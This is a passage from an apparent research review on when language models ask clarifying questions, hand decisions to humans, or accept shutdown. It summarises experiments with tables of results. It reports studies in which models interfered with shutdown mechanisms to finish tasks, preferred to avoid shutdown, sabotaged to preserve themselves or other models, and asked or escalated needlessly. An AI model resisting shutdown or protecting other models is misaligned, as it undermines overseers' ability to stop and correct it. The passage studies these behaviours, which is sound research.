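| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its samples | 67.3% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 63.9% |

When they could see the samples, both models became better at choosing to answer the questions they were likely to get right. Their choices also varied with the entropy of their own answers, which had not happened with instructions alone. However, fewer of the questions they asked about were labelled ambiguous, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is for a model to act on its own uncertainty.

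The models' sampled answers differed both because the models were unsure what the user meant and because they were unsure of the facts, and the models often failed to distinguish the two. When their samples named different actors for the same role, they sometimes invented film adaptations and asked which one the user meant. Such a question results from the model's uncertainty, but the user can't resolve that uncertainty. Replies to clarifying questions reduced the entropy of later answers by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.7% for OLMo3-7B.

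### A missing connection or a textual cue?

If models already hold the right uncertainty and training has failed to connect it to asking, better rewards could solve much of the problem. The best evidence for this view comes from Baan and colleagues, who found that models that almost never asked began to act on variation in their own answers as soon as they could see it. Wang and colleagues' result also fits, since training sharply increased asking without measurably changing what probes could decode. But Baan and colleagues collected the sampled answers themselves and told the model how to interpret them, and nobody has shown that the questions from Wang and colleagues' trained model depended on the decoded signal.

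The look-alike pieces are the best evidence that models rely on a textual cue, because the models' stated uncertainty barely changed when the number of possible goals changed but the wording stayed the same. A missing connection between uncertainty and action can't explain that result, because a model that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to act on. Models also often call clear questions ambiguous, which suggests that they recognize ambiguity only crudely.

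Still, a cue can't fully explain when models ask. GPT-5 sometimes asked more where another model had made mistakes, and one can predict from a model's sampled answers which questions it is likely to get wrong. The evidence suggests that models have usable but noisy information about whether their answers are right, and much less about which of several goals a particular user has. Rewarding questions more strongly would tie asking to whatever information models have, so gaps in that information would also affect when they ask.

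Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid human ambiguity labels by measuring how much several different models' answers to each request disagree. Another model judges whether information is missing, and a further one resolves conflicts between the two signals. They then train a single model on the resulting decisions, first by imitation and then with GRPO. These labels reflect other models' uncertainty, and the trained model can learn to predict them from the wording of a request, much as it could with human labels.

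## Whether learned asking adapts, and whether it brings deference

A model that asks whenever certain words appear in a request can be expected to keep asking even when questions are penalized more heavily or become unnecessary. Researchers have tried increasing the penalty for asking language models' users a question, and letting users correct a wrong answer afterwards. Both changes can be used to test whether a model asks because it is uncertain or out of habit.

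### When questions become more expensive

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant that reads the cost of a question as part of its instructions. One copy of Gemma 2 9B plays a user and another plays the assistant. The user asks something like "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", and only the user's copy is told whether this means the men's team or the women's. The assistant can guess, give an answer for each meaning, or ask one question first. The score is

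R = accuracy − α · (questions asked) − β · (words in the final answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt states both costs. In training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

The best choice for a given request depends on these numbers. On ambiguous requests about financial tables, always asking raised the untrained model's accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7. Each question therefore added about 10 points on average, enough to justify a penalty of 2 but not 20. Covering both meanings might take eight extra words, which would subtract 0.8 points at the lowest β and 40 at the highest.

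The training method is reinforced self-training. For each request, the system samples 192 conversations, or about five for every combination of costs and strategy. It finds the strategy with the best average score under each pair of costs, then trains the assistant to imitate the best conversations that used that strategy. The updated assistant produces the next batch, and the process runs for three rounds. The system averages scores because a single lucky guess can outscore a sensible question. With so many samples, it can also compare asking with guessing, which GRPO can't do when a small group of attempts contains no questions.

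The results below are averages over the nine pairs of costs. The "best in hindsight" rows show what the trained model would have scored if it had used the strategy that turned out best for each request and pair of costs.

| Requests and policy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Score on ambiguous requests | Score on clear requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge: prompted only | 66.8% | 64.8% | −34.5 | −15.0 |
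| General knowledge: always answer | 0% | 0% | 1.3 | 26.7 |
| General knowledge: trained | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| General knowledge: best in hindsight | 35.8% | 20.0% | 15.8 | 42.1 |
| Financial tables: prompted only | 18.0% | 4.8% | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Financial tables: always answer | 0% | 0% | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Financial tables: trained | 42.9% | 20.6% | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Financial tables: best in hindsight | 43.5% | 15.6% | 65.2 | 71.0 |

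The trained model asked less often at higher values of α on both sets of requests. Without training, the model didn't respond sensibly to the penalty for asking. On general knowledge, it asked more often as the penalty got higher, and prompting it to reason about the penalties first only flattened this trend.

Berant and colleagues then tested the trained model with penalties that had never appeared in training. Its rate of asking fell smoothly as the penalty for asking rose, and the rate at each new penalty lay between the rates at the neighbouring penalties from training. How often it covered several meanings followed the same pattern as the penalty for words rose.

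This is the closest result to what the theory predicts for a trained language model. Although the reward contained no bonus for asking and no ambiguity labels, training more than doubled how often the model asked about ambiguous financial requests. A model that had learned a single fixed threshold could not have passed the test with new costs.

A good ambiguity detector could still produce much of this pattern. The new costs lay between familiar ones and appeared in the same place in the prompt, so a model could pass by learning to ask about vague requests less often as the number rises. An ideal assistant would drop its least useful questions first as the cost rises, but Berant and colleagues report only how often the model asked, not whether it dropped questions in that order. The trained model also asked questions in response to a fifth to a quarter of the clear requests, although always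 asking about these had lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Some of those questions may have been worthwhile, since asking sometimes turned out to be the best strategy for clear requests, but a strategy can also turn out best by luck.

Part of the higher score comes from the model learning to write better answers, rather than learning when to ask. Its accuracy on clear financial requests rose to 79.5, from 71.5 when the untrained model always answered directly. Reinforced self-training also only approximates the reinforcement learning that PPO and GRPO carry out. The result shows that a score based on outcomes and penalties can teach a 9-billion-parameter model to adjust its asking, but not that ordinary policy-gradient training would find the same policy.

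### When the user can correct the answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote the value-of-information rule into their assistant, REVOIR, so it can serve as a benchmark for trained models. They compared it with other methods on ambiguous questions under two conditions. In one, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, a simulated user could reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant.

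An assistant that follows this rule should ask fewer questions when corrections are possible. These are the average numbers per conversation for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Questions when the answer was final | Questions when the user could correct it | Questions plus corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.94 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limit | 5.57 | 2.58 | 3.85 |
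| Information gain, tightest word limit | 1.96 | 2.24 | 3.63 |
| Information gain, loosest word limit | 9.06 | 8.53 | 10.21 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 9.91 | 11.86 |
| Prompted to reason before each step | 3.80 | 4.45 | 5.09 |
| Fine-tuned, many questions in training | 3.28 | 4.14 | 4.97 |
| Fine-tuned, fewer questions in training | 2.36 | 3.47 | 4.33 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when corrections were possible. It was also the only method whose total of questions and corrections fell, at every word limit except the tightest. The fine-tuned models asked roughly one more question per conversation, when under the theory they should have asked fewer. Their questions also didn't help much. When the first answer was final, the fine-tuned models scored 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.49 for the same model answering directly.

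The fine-tuned models had learned to ask whatever would help them match a teacher that had access to the right answer. Their training ignored the downside of asking and did not use policy gradients. Their failure therefore shows that a model can learn to ask without learning to adapt, but it is weak evidence about what a reward for whole conversations would teach.

One model outside this comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, did respond in the right direction. It already asked few questions, and under most methods it almost stopped asking when it expected corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that such quirks reflect differences in how companies train their models to reason.

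More reasoning didn't produce more questions. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason before each step, asked very few questions at any setting above "low" effort, and more effort didn't consistently improve its answers. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models spend the extra effort composing a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the question. However, nobody had trained these models on this task, and the prompt gave them no explicit penalty for asking, so the result describes their default behavior.

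Rarely asking questions isn't always a mistake, either. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, the model scored higher by answering directly than by any method that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalize length. An assistant that isn't penalized for extra words has little reason to ask when it can answer every meaning of a question, as Berant's formula also implies.

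The second comparison used household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. An existing fine-tuned model satisfied 44% of the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% for people it had no examples of and 59% for people it had examples of, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the existing model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The penalty for asking a question was almost zero in this test, so REVOIR asked less mainly because it predicted that most answers would make no difference.

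REVOIR's advantage here came partly from examples of other people's preferences in its prompt. Without them it satisfied about 50%, still more than the fine-tuned model. Both systems used versions of Llama 3.1, so the gap suggests that a model can often supply the possible goals and likely replies when a program prompts it for them, even if it hasn't learned in training to use them on its own. But on the ambiguous questions, REVOIR used at least four times as many tokens as the same small model prompted to reason.

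### Handing over a decision

The robot in the off-switch game can act at once or leave the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave language models a similar choice. A model predicts what a person decided in a real case, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer rated higher. It then either acts on its prediction or hands the case to a human. If a wrong action costs R times as much as a handover, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least

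1 − 1/R

When a mistake is four times as costly, this is 75%.

Each case came with a statement of how reliable a simple prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. All eight models handed over fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose, but some were much more cautious than others. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. On the fitted trend, two other models would have handed over most cases even at 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted these thresholds, and models that overestimated their own accuracy weren't consistently more willing to act.

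Telling the models the cost of a mistake helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. With a cost ratio of four, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and handing over in 62% of cases. Stating the cost raised this to 64%, extended reasoning alone left it at 62%, and doing both raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised accuracy from 65% to 87%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the Qwen model to imitate worked calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt and compared the expected costs. After this training, it chose correctly in nearly every case, including film recommendations, which the training data did not cover. But when they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures, and its success rate fell to about 84%. It had learned the decision rule but not how to form the estimate the rule requires. An assistant that follows a stated question cost could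 have the same weakness if nobody tells it how likely each goal is.

### Accepting a stop

In an assistance game, the same belief leads the model both to choose to hand over a decision and to give way when the person interrupts. Training need not connect the two behaviors. The folder assistant might learn to ask "Which files do you mean?" from thousands of conversations about vague requests without ever seeing a user say "Stop" halfway through a deletion.

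Deference can also arise without uncertainty about the goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to longer tasks in which a machine either acts or asks for oversight. The rewards the machine learned from give it an incentive to permit oversight, so its willingness to be corrected depends on the situations those rewards covered.

Tests of shutdown in language models have given mixed results. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) summarizes two of these tests. Perez and colleagues (2023) used questionnaires and found that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models tools and an unfinished task, and some of the models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

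The wording of the instructions has a large effect on whether a model complies with shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a series of maths problems. Before it could submit its answers, a message told it that the next step would shut it down. If the instructions had warned it that this might happen and that it must comply, it went straight to the next step in 84% of runs. If they also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it did so in all 1,000 runs, even when told that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task was finished. Any other first action counted as a failure, even a harmless one such as looking around.

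The clearer instructions worked just as well for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But Palisade Research, which designed the original test, found that its own clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, confirmed it was less effective, and did not claim that its own instructions would work everywhere.

Gemini deferred less when its instructions were ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that an assistant that can't tell whether a person cares more about the answers or the shutdown should treat an order to stop as strong evidence of what the person wants. But the experiment doesn't isolate uncertainty, because clarifying the instructions made the model surer of what the user wanted and also informed it that the user wanted it to stop. A model that simply follows its most explicit instruction would behave the same way.

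Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation. A commenter on the post objected that the models may well recognize that staying on would help them finish, but give more weight to an explicit order. If so, developers would need a new instruction for every situation where a model might have a reason to resist correction. Deference that came from uncertainty about the user's goal would extend to new situations without new instructions, as long as the uncertainty lasted.

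Pressure to complete a goal seems to matter in other tests too. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the goal. But it also reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models without prompts that stressed a goal.

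Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for stable preferences about shutdown, human oversight and four other outcomes. Eight models played a game in which they chose a number, and the number worth the most points came with a consequence, such as shutdown, at a stated severity from 0 to 10. A model with a consistent attitude should either give up the points above some level of severity or never give them up. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no detectable one. Choosing a number in a game is very different from being interrupted during a task, but the results give no sign of a general attitude to being stopped that learning to ask could have strengthened.

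### Asking and deferring in the same models

If one belief produced both asking and deferring, we might expect models that ask more to defer more too. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on both. In 500 tests, a simulated user left out crucial information, and a model scored well by asking for it. In another 500, the user asked the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and the model scored well by leaving the decision to the user.

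The two scores have almost nothing to do with each other. Their correlation across the 25 models is about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some of the contrasts are extreme:

| Model | Asking score | Deferring score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.1% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 80.5% |
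| Grok 4 | 78.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 37.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's changes took the model from almost never asking to asking most of the time, while its deferring score fell. The October version's asking score also dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as an instruction to act as a helpful assistant or a limit on the length of the reply. Neither addition gives the model any information about what is missing, so a model that asked because it was uncertain would have had little reason to ask less.

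Instructions also affect the two behaviours differently. Sturgeon and colleagues told nine newer models either to support the user's autonomy or to be direct and avoid follow-up questions. On average, deferring scores were 30 percentage points higher with the first instruction than with the second, and asking scores were 13 points higher. DeepSeek-V3.2's deferring score differed by 51 points and its asking score by only 14. The first instruction explicitly told the models not to take control of important decisions, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

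This is suggestive evidence that asking and deferring are separate habits. But with only 25 models, many of them closely related, a moderate correlation in either direction could have gone undetected. Leaving a career choice to the user is also different from a model letting itself be stopped. A model may decline to choose someone's job because its developers trained it not to give that kind of advice, even if it is sure what the person wants.

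No study appears to vary how sure a model is of a user's goal and measure whether it accepts being stopped. The handover experiment comes closest, because its models had to estimate a human decision, but nobody interrupted them. A direct test could use the folder assistant. In half of the runs, an earlier message would make clear which files the user wants deleted, and in the other half it would leave two possibilities. The user would then say "Stop" at the same point in every run. If the assistant allows for human error and the same belief governs both asking and stopping, it should ask more and accept the stop more readily when the goal is unclear.

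In a second experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model to ask questions, using rewards like Berant's and no examples of interruptions, and then compare how it and an untrained copy respond to "Stop". If the trained copy complied more often when the goal was unclear, that would suggest that learning to ask had also taught it to defer.

A model that obeyed every instruction to stop, however confident it was, would fail the first test, but it might well be safer than one that passed. Like the small, hard-coded component that Carey recommends, its obedience wouldn't weaken as the model became more confident. Developers who want this would have to train for it directly and test it separately from clarifying questions.
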